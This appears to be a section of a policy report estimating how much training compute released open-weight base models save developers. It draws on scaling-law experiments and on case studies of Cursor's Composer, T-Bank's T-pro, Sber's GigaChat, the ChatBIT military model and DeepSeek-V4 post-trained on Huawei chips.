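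Each base first trained on D1 tokens of general web text. In some runs it then continued on D2 tokens of code or mathematics with its architecture unchanged. In others, Liew and Kato enlarged the model and trained it on D2 more tokens of web text. One way to enlarge a model is stacking, which copies all its layers and puts the copies on top of the originals. In every case this formula fitted the final loss best:

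L = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 log D1) + E

A and E are constants, and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The factor with α1 lowers the starting loss for a better-trained base. The exponent on D2 sets how fast further training lowers the loss. The α3 term weakens that exponent as D1 grows, so a heavily trained base improves more slowly, which Liew and Kato call saturation. They found that such bases also produced larger gradients, the values used to update the weights during training, and suggest that this makes further progress harder.

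If further training goes on long enough, starting again from random weights becomes the better choice. Liew and Kato define the break-even point, D*, for a model that stacking has doubled in size. If the base trains on D* tokens and the doubled model on another D*, the result has the same loss as a model of the doubled size trained from random weights on D* tokens, so the base has saved nothing. They put D* at 13 trillion tokens for a base with 100 billion parameters.

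Their published coefficients allow a check, after adding a term for model size to the formula. For the 200-billion-parameter model trained from random weights, the loss is the sum of a data term, a size term and E:

10.383 × (13 × 10^12)^(−0.092) + 10.085 × (2 × 10^11)^(−0.105) + 0.041 = 0.645 + 0.656 + 0.041 = 1.34

For the stacked model, α1 is 0.087, α2 is 0.119 and α3 is 0.003. With a natural logarithm, the exponent on D2 comes to −0.028, and the loss is:

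33.394 × (13 × 10^12)^(−0.087 − 0.028) + 22.471 × (10^11)^(−0.173) + 0.041 = 1.02 + 0.28 + 0.04 = 1.35

The two losses agree to within rounding. If the developer has enough compute for only 1 trillion tokens of further training, the stacked model's loss is 1.42. A model starting from random weights would need about 3.6 trillion tokens to reach that loss. The base therefore saves the developer 2.6 trillion tokens of training at 200 billion parameters, or 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about 40 percent of the 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the base.

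These numbers illustrate the method but are poor forecasts. The example uses a base model 100 times larger than any Liew and Kato trained, and the result depends heavily on α3, which they publish to three decimal places. Raising α3 from 0.0030 to 0.0031 moves the break-even point from about 12 trillion tokens to less than 1 trillion. The rounded coefficients also give a loss of 1.96 for a run in which Liew and Kato measured 2.19.

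The measured losses are firmer evidence. Liew and Kato doubled the size of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, starting from bases trained on either 9 billion or 74 billion tokens. After 148 billion tokens of further training, the model from the better-trained base had a loss 0.008 lower. After 258 billion, the gap had halved to 0.004, still about three times the estimated error. The formula predicts that the model from the less-trained base will eventually overtake the other, but Liew and Kato did not clearly observe this in any run.

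### What carries over when the architecture stays the same

The 13-trillion-token figure applies to enlarging a model, but most downloaders will keep the architecture unchanged. If they also continue training on the same kind of data, Liew and Kato expect the loss to depend simply on the total number of tokens, D1 + D2, so each earlier token would count as much as a later one.

That rule fails when the data changes. When Liew and Kato fitted the simple sum to their runs on code and mathematics, the error was about 13 times that of their own formula. Saturation therefore also affects developers who download a model and train it on a new subject, though Liew and Kato found it more serious in stacking.

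The advantage can disappear much sooner when a model is converted to a different architecture. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, turned dense models into mixture-of-experts models by copying part of each layer to make the experts and adding a router with random weights. For a dense model with 1 billion parameters, they estimated a break-even point of only about 4 billion tokens, whereas the later formula for stacking gives nearly 90 trillion for a base of the same size. The untrained router may explain part of this gap, but the gap also shows that such fits give only a rough estimate of the break-even point.

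In other experiments, reusing a base model saved as much compute as training it had taken, or more. Liew and Kato cite an earlier conversion in which a base trained on 2 trillion tokens needed only 0.4 trillion more to match a model trained on 2.4 trillion from random weights. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) report the largest test in *Beyond Sunk Costs*. They enlarged a mixture-of-experts model from 17 billion to 70 billion parameters, using 1 trillion tokens. Its average accuracy was 10.6 percent higher than that of a model trained from random weights with the same additional compute. When they also counted the compute used to train the base, the enlarged model did about as well as a large model trained from random weights with the same total compute, or slightly better.

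*μpscaling small models* (2026) reports that widening a small language model, GPT-2, saved even more compute relative to what the base used. Training the base took 1.06 × 10^19 FLOP, and training the widened model took another 0.65 × 10^19. Together that was still less than the wide model needed from random weights, so the base saved more compute than its own training used. The saving is possible because a small model learns common patterns with little compute and the enlarged model inherits them.

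### A checkpoint's place on a training curve

Another approach estimates how much training on the new data alone would have brought a model to the checkpoint's level. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Meituan, call this the equivalent pre-training compute in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*. They trained models of 100 million and 500 million parameters on a target mixture of web text, mathematics and code, and fitted a curve of loss against compute. They measure a checkpoint's loss on the target mixture and find the compute at which the curve reaches that loss. They then add the compute of the planned further training and treat the total as one continuous run.

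They applied this to a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that training took about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. By the curve, it was worth 7.0 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/400 of that amount and less than the 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP planned for further training on 55 billion tokens.

This low estimate more likely reflects the method than the true value of the earlier training. It implies that almost none of the base's training counted toward the new mixture, which is hard to believe because 82 percent of that mixture was general web text. The credited compute would train a model of this size on only 15 billion tokens, and nobody would expect that model to match one trained on 6 trillion. Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a small error in the loss becomes a very large error in the compute. The curve also came from models at most a sixteenth of the size.

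Zhou and colleagues used the figure to choose the learning rate and batch size, which requires only a rough position on the curve. It worked well for that purpose, as the learning rate they predicted gave an average test score of 51.3, compared with 47.6 for a rate ten times as high. The figure is a poor measure of saved compute. At best, it suggests that loss on a chosen data mixture can fail to reflect most of what a base model has learned.

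### Released weights against random weights

Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*. They trained small models to give the next step of an artificial proof without writing out any reasoning. A problem's difficulty is its lookahead, the number of steps the model has to search ahead to tell the right next step from a wrong one. A model moved up one level of difficulty whenever it got 98 percent of recent problems right.

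Pythia-1.4B and Qwen3-0.6B were each trained twice, once from released weights and once from random weights. From random weights, Pythia reached a lookahead of 23 and Qwen reached 35 with 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1,400 H100-hours at 30 percent utilisation. From released weights, Pythia reached the same level with about 53 times less compute, and Qwen with about 117 times less.

Ratios like these don't show how the compute saved compares with the compute used to train the base. Pythia's developers also published checkpoints from different points in its training, and Huang and colleagues started some runs from those. The checkpoint at step 100,000 had been trained on about 210 billion tokens, which took 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

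| Lookahead reached | FLOP from random weights | FLOP from step 100,000 | Compute saved, as a share of the checkpoint's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.0 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 4% |
| 16 | 6.4 × 10^20 | 7.3 × 10^18 | 36% |
| 24 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^19 | 91% |
| 32 | 4.4 × 10^21 | 6.7 × 10^19 | 246% |

The same checkpoint saved 1/25 of its own training compute on an easy goal and 2.5 times its training compute on a harder one. An easy goal takes little compute to reach from scratch, so there is little to save. For still harder goals, the saving may have no limit. Huang and colleagues fitted curves suggesting that Qwen would level off at a lookahead of about 120 when trained from random weights and about 324 when trained from released ones. If so, more compute on this task would not get a model that started from random weights to a lookahead between those two levels.

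They also compared early and late checkpoints, which matters for the net saving because a constrained developer usually already has a weaker base model. To reach a lookahead of 24, the model needed about 9 times less compute from step 100,000 than from step 1,000. But the step-1,000 checkpoint, trained on only 2.1 billion tokens, already provided 86 percent of the later checkpoint's saving over random weights. Training on the other 208 billion tokens took about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP and saved a further 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly an eighth as much.

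This was not the case for harder goals. With 5 × 10^20 FLOP, the step-1,000 and step-10,000 checkpoints both stopped at a lookahead of 27, while the step-100,000 checkpoint reached 57.

These results come from one artificial task, with one run per condition. The models starting from random weights also used different learning rates and batch sizes, because the settings that suited released weights barely worked for them. The exact percentages would change on another task, but there is little reason to doubt that the value of starting from a released model depends on how demanding the goal is.

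### Other languages and misaligned goals

Adding a new language is probably the most common reason for a state program to continue training a base model. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) continued training a multilingual base model with 2 billion parameters separately in each of eight languages, and compared each result with a model trained from scratch on that language alone. The multilingual model was ahead at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. English made up 5 percent of the base model's original training text and each of the other languages only 1.4 percent, so a base model trained on more of the target language would probably have kept its lead longer.

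Longpre and colleagues also measured how much languages help each other when a model is trained on two at once. Pairs that share a script did better than pairs that don't, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. This suggests that an English-heavy base model would adapt more easily to Indonesian, which also uses the Latin script, than to Russian, though today's large base models have usually been trained on a lot of both.

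*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining sometimes left models worse after post-training, because their weights became more sensitive to change. Its theoretical analysis predicts the most damage when the new task fits poorly with the pretraining task. Huang and colleagues saw no such harm, since their latest checkpoint was the best at every level they reported. However, that checkpoint was trained on 210 billion tokens, which is few by current standards.

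### The rule for a constrained actor

When the data and architecture stay much the same, starting from a released model saves a developer D1 ÷ (D1 + D2) of the total training compute, where D1 is the number of tokens the model has already trained on and D2 is the number the developer adds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has trained on 33 trillion tokens. A lab that continues it on 300 billion similar tokens needs about 82,000 H100-hours at 30 percent utilisation, whereas training from random weights to the same point would take 9.1 million, so the download saves 99 percent of the compute. If the lab continued for another 33 trillion tokens, the download would still save about 9 million H100-hours, but that would be half of the total.

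The more the actor's goal, language or architecture differs from the base model's, the fewer of those 9 million hours the base model saves. The experiments don't reliably show how much any particular change reduces the saving. But even if only a tenth remained, the base model would save 900,000 H100-hours, more than five weeks' work for 1,000 H100s.

A developer short of chips also takes longer to reach the break-even points. Training a 200-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 14 million H100-hours, or 20 months on 1,000 H100s. If the true break-even point is nearer 1 trillion tokens, as a tiny change in α3 would imply, the same lab would reach it in about six weeks. Either way, a developer with plenty of chips reaches the break-even point sooner and is better able to start again from scratch.

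### From a billion parameters to a trillion

Most of these experiments used models with 2 billion parameters or fewer, while the strongest open models have more than a trillion. The gap in training compute is even larger, with Liew and Kato's largest base model using about 5 × 10^20 FLOP and V4-Pro using 20,000 times as much.

The studies also disagree about whether earlier training is worth more or less as models get larger. Hernandez and colleagues found that larger models transfer more. In Longpre and colleagues' fit, break-even compute grows with model size N as N^1.65, so the break-even number of tokens grows as N^0.65. For a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, the break-even point for a new language would be 1.2 to 2.3 trillion tokens. But Liew and Kato's break-even point falls with size, from 13 trillion tokens for a 100-billion-parameter base to under 3 trillion for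 a trillion-parameter one. The conflict may arise because Liew and Kato enlarged their models and the others did not, but no experiment has tested that at scale.

It is unclear whether today's large base models count as heavily trained. V4-Pro was trained on only about 21 tokens per total parameter but about 670 per active parameter, far more than the roughly 140 for the most heavily trained base in Liew and Kato's 0.5-billion-parameter runs. Saturation should be severe if the active count is the right measure and mild if the total count is, and which one applies can't be settled from the experiments on dense models.

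The 70-billion-parameter test by Wang and colleagues is the closest to current practice, because it used a mixture-of-experts model and a trillion tokens. Its result favours reuse, as does Moonshot's decision to continue training Kimi K2 for about as many tokens as it had already seen. The direction of the small experiments probably holds for a trillion parameters, but their exponents and break-even points should not be applied at that scale. A proper test would require training a second model of that size from random weights as a comparison, which would take millions of H100-hours.

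## Developers who built on someone else's model

The experiments described so far mostly used small models. Some developers have trained a released base model into a full-scale product and published enough to compare their own compute with the compute used to train the base. Developers cut off from leading chips rarely publish such figures, and the best-documented comparison comes from a company with plenty of chips.

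### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American coding tool now called Grok Build, lets programmers hand software tasks to an AI model. In March 2026 its maker launched its own model, Composer 2, without saying what it was based on. After users spotted references to Kimi and asked about them, the company confirmed that it had started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership.

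Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. Cursor's own training then made up the other three quarters, and the base spared it

0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33

or about a third on top of what it spent itself. For every 100 chip-hours that Cursor paid for, it got the benefit of about 33 more that Moonshot had already paid for.

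Composer 2.5 followed on May 18, 2026, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). It starts from the same K2.5 checkpoint, but Cursor says 85 percent of the compute went into its own further training and reinforcement learning. This time, the base model therefore saved Cursor about 18 percent of the compute that Cursor itself used (0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.18).

Cursor saved the same amount of compute on both models by skipping K2.5's pretraining, which took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5.4 million H100-hours at 30 percent utilisation. But it added more training of its own for Composer 2.5. If the two percentages are right, the added training took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2 and 3.3 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5. The larger figure is more than three times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

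These totals depend on how Cursor counted, which it has not explained. A chart on a later version of Cursor's page, *Composer*, divides the base's share between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, and Build Fast with AI reads the two bars as 7.5 percent each. An equal split matches the token counts, since Moonshot's two runs were about equally long. So Cursor probably counted both runs and measured them by their pretraining.

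It is less clear whether the percentages refer to FLOP or to chip-hours. The difference could be large, because reinforcement learning runs at lower utilisation than pretraining. If the percentages refer to FLOP, and the base model was trained at 30 percent utilisation and Cursor did all its training at 10 percent, the base model would account for under 6 percent of the chip-hours instead of 15 percent.

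### What Cursor's own compute went into

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how the first model was trained. Cursor started with continued pretraining on mostly code, using Nvidia B300s. Most of that stage used sequences of 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase at 256,000 and a brief round of training on example tasks. Cursor then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions. The model received a code base and a task, worked with the same tools that Cursor's customers use, and earned a reward based on the quality of the result. The job ran on GPUs in three regions. Each attempt needed its own small virtual computer, and the system that supplied them could manage hundreds of thousands at a time in a single cluster.

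| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | no figure | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 made by far its largest gain on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs in several programming languages, it scored less than a point above the score Moonshot reported for K2.5. Adding three times as much compute as went into the base model therefore helped a great deal on the work Cursor cared about and perhaps very little elsewhere. Composer 2.5, with nearly twice as much added compute as Composer 2, gained another 6.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7.6 on Terminal-Bench.

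A constrained lab that wanted to repeat Composer 2.5 could download K2.5 for free. It would still need about 31 million H100-hours for the remaining training at 30 percent utilisation, which would take three and a half years on 1,000 H100s. This is the least favourable case for the value of a released base, because Cursor wanted a coding agent that could compete with the best closed models and chose to do a very large amount of further training to get it. A lab with a less ambitious goal gets a much larger share of its model's training compute from the download.

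Fifteen percent of the compute also does not mean 15 percent of the ability. Cursor gave copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same short training on examples and the same reinforcement learning run. The copies that predicted code better beforehand earned more reward afterwards. A weaker base would presumably have made Composer worse too, and nobody knows whether extra reinforcement learning could have closed the gap, or how much it would have taken.

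### What Cursor would have done without K2.5

The split gives only the gross saving. The net saving depends on what Cursor would have done without K2.5, which no compute disclosure can settle. Cursor's own tests suggest it had a good alternative. GLM-5, another Chinese model with published weights, scored higher than K2.5 on all three benchmarks: 42.7 against 36.0 on CursorBench, 66.9 against 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual, and 59.6 against 47.3 on Terminal-Bench.

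Cursor chose K2.5 after comparing how well each candidate predicted the company's own code, how much it knew about coding, how well it kept track of changing state, and how efficiently it would run. K2.5 may well have been the better starting point by those measures. But if GLM-5 was nearly as good, the net saving from K2.5 was a small part of 5.4 million H100-hours, perhaps only the compute for some additional continued pretraining.

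Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI instead of starting from a released base. The new model is much larger and uses ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times the total for Composer 2.5, it comes to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and K2.5's pretraining would equal 1.5 percent of that. Cursor says the project can use a data center with computing power equal to a million H100s, which could do that much computation in about 15 days at 30 percent utilisation. A developer with those resources has little to gain from reusing a released model and, as the experiments on enlarging models suggest, may even lose by it, but no constrained actor has close to that much compute.

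### T-Bank adds Russian to Qwen

T-Bank has more than 46 million customers and, as a Russian bank, is cut off from leading chips. In December 2024 its parent group published T-pro 1.0, a model with 32 billion parameters that anyone may download. The developers started from Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already been trained on roughly 18 trillion tokens.

T-Tech's model card, *T-pro-it-1.0*, lists the data the company used to train an existing model further. The first stage used 100 billion tokens of Russian web text, books, code and the company's own data. It also included some English, which helps a model keep what it already knows. The second stage used 40 billion tokens, some of them instructions with answers. Two final rounds of tuning used a billion tokens each.

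The bank's 140 billion tokens are about 0.8 percent of the number used to pretrain Qwen. At 30 percent utilisation, Qwen's pretraining would take about 3.2 million H100-hours and the bank's additional training about 25,000. If all tokens count equally, Qwen's pretraining made up more than 99 percent of the final model's training. Even if only a tenth of it remained useful after the change of language, that would still be worth 320,000 H100-hours, about 13 times what the bank used.

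T-Technologies (2024), the parent group, announced a smaller saving, putting costs 80 to 90 percent below those of companies that train from scratch. That would make training from scratch only five to ten times as expensive as adapting Qwen, whereas the token counts differ by a factor of about 130. The group was probably counting the whole cost of making a model, including staff, data collection and testing, which cost money on either route and so reduce the percentage saved. It may also have had smaller models in mind, because few companies in Russia had trained on anything like 18 trillion tokens.

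The additions improved the model's Russian. On MERA, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning in Russian, the score rose from 0.578 for the tuned version of Qwen to 0.629. On a test where a judge compares open-ended answers to hard Russian prompts, the score rose from 74.5 to 90.2. The score on one coding test fell slightly, from 0.825 to 0.805.

T-Bank had alternatives too. On MERA, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters scored 0.574 and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion scored 0.567, about the same as Qwen. On a harder test of knowledge in Russian, Gemma scored only 0.470 against Qwen's 0.637, but Llama scored 0.653. Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen, so it takes more than twice as much compute to train further or to run. Without Qwen, the bank would more likely have used that extra compute than obtained 3.2 million H100-hours to train its own model.

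### T-pro 2.0 and the second kind of saving

The successor needed even less. According to *T-pro 2.0* (2025), T-Tech's developers started from Qwen3-32B, which had been trained on about 36 trillion tokens, and added 40 billion. By the same arithmetic, training the base model would have taken 6.4 million H100-hours, and training on the added tokens about 7,000. A further round of training on example answers took 9 hours on 32 H100s, or 288 chip-hours. American rules bar the export of H100s to Russia, and the developers do not say how they got access to them.

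Qwen3 splits Russian words into many short tokens, so the developers replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in its vocabulary with Cyrillic ones. On Russian Wikipedia, this cut the average word from 3.12 tokens to 2.38, so the model processes about a quarter fewer tokens for the same text. The model had not been trained on the new entries, but its loss fell steeply over the first 4 billion tokens of further training and then levelled off. Those first 4 billion tokens took only about 700 H100-hours.

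The developers also tried mixing ordinary web text and code into the 40 billion tokens. The mixed version did worse on most mathematics and reasoning tests than one trained on instructions and answers alone, scoring 0.60 against 0.67 on Russian translations of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The developers link this result to the finding that heavily trained models are harder to adapt. The result is encouraging for developers with limited compute, because it suggests that a small amount of well-chosen material can improve a model more than a large amount of raw text.

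That material also came from released models. A much larger open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rewrote the final answer in every conversation used for the 40 billion tokens. Together with DeepSeek-V3, it also produced eight candidate answers for each general instruction in the later training set. Because of this distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, T-Tech did not have to build a strong teacher. It still takes chips to run one. Passing all 40 billion tokens through the larger Qwen once would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a quarter of the FLOP needed to train on them. But at 5 percent utilisation, which is plausible for generating text, it would take about 10,000 H100-hours, more than the training itself.

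The scores show which abilities came with the download:

| Test | Qwen3-32B | T-pro 2.0 | GigaChat 2 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERA, general Russian | 0.582 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| ruMMLU-Pro, knowledge in Russian | 0.677 | 0.697 | 0.649 |
| Arena Hard Ru, open-ended answers | 84.0 | 91.1 | 61.4 |
| T-Math, Russian olympiad problems | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.142 |
| ruAIME 2024, competition mathematics | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.102 |

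T-pro 2.0 writes better Russian than Alibaba's Qwen3, the model it is built on, but it is no better at competition mathematics, where nearly all its ability came from Qwen3. GigaChat 2 Max, from the Russian bank Sber, is about as good as T-pro at general Russian and far worse at mathematics. The comparison is a little unfair, because Qwen3 and T-pro reason at length before they answer. DeepSeek-V3, which also answers without long reasoning, scored only 0.278 on the T-Math benchmark. But training a model to reason this way takes compute, and T-Bank got that ability free with Qwen3's weights.

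### Sber trains its own

Sber, Russia's largest bank, took the opposite course with its GigaChat models. In *GigaChat Family* (2025), Mamedov, Kosarev, Leleytner and colleagues say they created the models from scratch because of a lack of base models made for Russian. Most of the good open models were English or multilingual, and the developers wanted one that handled Russian language and culture properly. They say the main obstacle is the amount of compute pretraining takes.

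Their small open model has 20 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active. It was trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, though the paper's breakdown by type of data adds up to only 8.3 trillion. They then used another 1.8 trillion tokens to train it to handle long texts. Later tests showed that a few thousand steps of this long-text training would have been enough, instead of tens of thousands. In total, training took about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, equivalent to 210,000 H100-hours at 30 percent utilisation.

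Sber may have used considerably more chip time than that. The paper reports that training the base model emitted 251 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That would be about 630,000 chip-hours, assuming 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of electricity and one kilowatt per chip, including cooling. Both assumptions are rough, but a threefold difference would not be surprising for a team with older chips or lower utilisation.

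Even the lower figure is eight times what T-Bank added to Qwen 2.5. The tuned GigaChat model still scored lower on MERA, at 0.512, than T-pro 1.0 (0.629) and T-lite (0.552), a 7-billion-parameter model that T-Bank also made from Qwen. Sber did get some benefit from the extra training, because GigaChat's design lets it run on less compute than either.

The later GigaChat models are much larger. GigaChat 3 Ultra has 702 billion parameters, with 36 billion active, and closely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3. Sber's AI group denies that it continued training DeepSeek's weights. ai-sage's *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)* describes the model as inspired by V3 but trained from scratch on the group's own data. V3 has about 671 billion parameters, so its weights wouldn't fit the new model without conversion. The claim is credible, though it rests on Sber's word.

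Sber does not say how many tokens it trained on. Each trillion would take about 200,000 H100-hours at 30 percent utilisation, so the run took about 3 million H100-hours if Sber used 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V3. Judging by the scores in *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, the model card for the next version, the preview hardly justified that compute. It did worse than the March 2025 release of V3, which Sber could have downloaded, on nine of the eleven tests with scores for both. It tied on one and did slightly better only on MERA.

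Version 3.1 overtook V3 on the same eleven tests, with an average of 0.666 against 0.648. In July 2026 Sber published GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which is smaller, with 432 billion parameters and 28 billion active. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* compares the base model with two of DeepSeek's:

| Average score | GigaChat 3.5 base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash base | DeepSeek-V3.2 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 general tests | 72.3 | 71.9 | 71.5 |
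| 3 mathematics tests | 78.1 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| 6 coding tests | 71.9 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Sber, a Russian bank, has trained a base model that roughly matches good Chinese ones, at least in its own tests. GigaChat's lead in general knowledge is thin, since DeepSeek's V4-Flash beat it on six of the eleven tests. Sber also left DeepSeek's stronger model, V4-Pro, out of the comparison. After post-training, GigaChat averaged 60.1 and V3.2 averaged 61.0, but GigaChat scored much lower on operating a computer from the command line (13.5 versus 29.2).

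Sber doesn't repeat the words "from scratch" in the card for GigaChat 3.5. The model's architecture differs more from DeepSeek's than GigaChat 3's does, because many layers use a form of attention that needs less memory for long texts. That doesn't rule out reused weights, since developers can convert them to a new architecture. Sber also published the base weights and a set of training checkpoints, as ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5* shows, so outsiders can search them for traces of another model.

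Developers who train a model from scratch can still use released models to produce training data. Sber trained GigaChat 3 on data that included about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic (model-written) text, such as questions and answers drawn from books. Sber does not name the models that generated this text. If some were open models from other companies, part of GigaChat 3's training also relied on those companies' compute, and comparing the models' weights would not reveal it.

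The two banks are the closest comparison between a constrained developer that built on a released model and one that didn't, but the comparison isn't controlled. Sber has a far larger budget, began earlier and wanted a family of models to sell, while T-Bank mainly wanted assistants for its own staff and customers. Sber's choice still shows that a constrained developer may not use a free base model even when it has access to one. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 3 million hours cost only $6 million. *T-pro 2.0* reports that Yandex, the Russian search company, also pretrained its small open model, YandexGPT-5-Lite.

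### Llama in China and the ChatBIT model

Chinese developers faced the same choice in 2023, when Meta's Llama models were the strongest that anyone could download. Some chose to train them further. The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca project added 20,000 Chinese tokens to Llama's vocabulary and continued its training on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, and later on 120 gigabytes. T-Tech did much the same with Russian two years later.

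Other developers borrowed only the design. The Beijing start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its Yi models but trained the weights itself, on about 3 trillion tokens. Training the 34-billion-parameter version would take about 570,000 H100-hours at 30 percent utilisation. Using Llama's architecture gave 01.AI a proven design and compatibility with existing software, but it saved almost no pretraining. People describe both kinds of model as "built on Llama", although only models that start from Llama's weights save compute on the scale discussed here.

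The best-known military case is ChatBIT, a model for answering questions on military subjects. Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described it in a June 2024 paper. They built it by training a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The paper became widely known after Reuters reported on it that November.

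ChatBIT's data set was tiny. If a record averaged 1,000 tokens, the whole set came to 100 million, and one pass through it would take about 7 H100-hours. Meta had trained the first Llama of that size on a trillion tokens, which would take about 72,000 H100-hours at the same utilisation. The researchers therefore skipped nearly all of the training, but the amount they skipped was small for a state, since a thousand H100s could have done it in three days. ChatBIT is good evidence that people working for the Chinese military use American weights, but weak evidence that those weights saved the military any important amount of compute.

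| Model | Base | Base's pretraining, H100-hours | Added by the developer, H100-hours | Added, as a share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.4 million | 16 million | 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.4 million | 31 million | 570% |
| T-pro 1.0 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.2 million | 25,000 | 0.8% |
| T-pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B | 6.4 million | 7,000 | 0.1% |
| ChatBIT | Llama 13B | 72,000 | about 7 | 0.01% |

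All the hours are based on an assumed 30 percent utilisation. The Composer rows are the least certain, because they depend on Cursor's percentages, and the last row depends on a guess about the length of a record.

The developers restricted by export controls added the least compute by far. A shortage of chips may be part of the reason, but their goals were also easier, since adding Russian or military vocabulary to a capable model takes much less training than building a leading coding agent. These are also only the developers who chose to publish. An intelligence service that trains a downloaded model on secret documents has no reason to announce it, and neither the model's maker nor anyone else would notice. Even Cursor, with a commercial product and millions of dollars at stake, named its base model only after users had identified it. The public cases therefore provide only a minimum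 for how often restricted developers use released models, and they can't be used to estimate how much compute secret programs add.

### DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei's chips

Those programs may not need American chips for the work that remains. In July 2026 a consortium led by Huawei reported that it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips at 34.22 percent utilisation, close to the 34 percent DeepSeek reached when it pretrained V3 on Nvidia's H800s.

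A chip with half the peak speed needs twice as many hours at the same utilisation, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The figure is also high for post-training, where Denain and Wu assumed 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. The figure may cover only training on finished answers and exclude the slower step of generating them.

The consortium adapted an existing base model, which is a much smaller job than making one. Pretraining a model like V4-Pro requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and one faulty chip or link can hold up all the rest. A modest round of reinforcement learning can run on far fewer chips, and the developer loses little by restarting a failed run.

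A released base model therefore helps a developer with Ascend chips more than the FLOP savings alone would indicate. The developer can skip pretraining, where slow links between chips and immature software cause the most problems, and do only the later training, which the consortium has shown these chips can handle. This extra benefit would shrink if Chinese chips proved able to pretrain a large model reliably. DeepSeek's plan to train V5 on Huawei hardware would test whether they can.

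## Comparison with China's own open models

Cursor and T-Bank each had a good alternative to the base model they chose, so the choice saved them much less compute than a whole pretraining run. A Chinese lab considering downloading an American model is in a similar position. Its net saving depends on how much better that model is than the best Chinese one, and researchers usually state such differences in months.

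### Measuring a gap in months

Most published estimates of the gap between models are backward-looking. A researcher takes the weaker model's score on a set of tests and counts the months since a leading model first reached that score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) contrasts this with the forward-looking gap, which is how long the weaker side will need to reach today's best score and therefore has to be forecast. In July 2026 scaling01 put Moonshot's newest model about five months behind by the backward measure, but expected Moonshot to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost nine months after that model's launch.

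The score has to combine many tests, and there are two common ways to do this. Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations. Each model gets one number for ability, and each benchmark gets two, one for difficulty and one for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores. A model doesn't need to have taken every test, and a hard test gives more information about a strong model than an easy test does.

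The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), applies a simpler version to individual tasks. The probability p that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescales ability so that 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 has roughly 13 times the odds of solving a given task.

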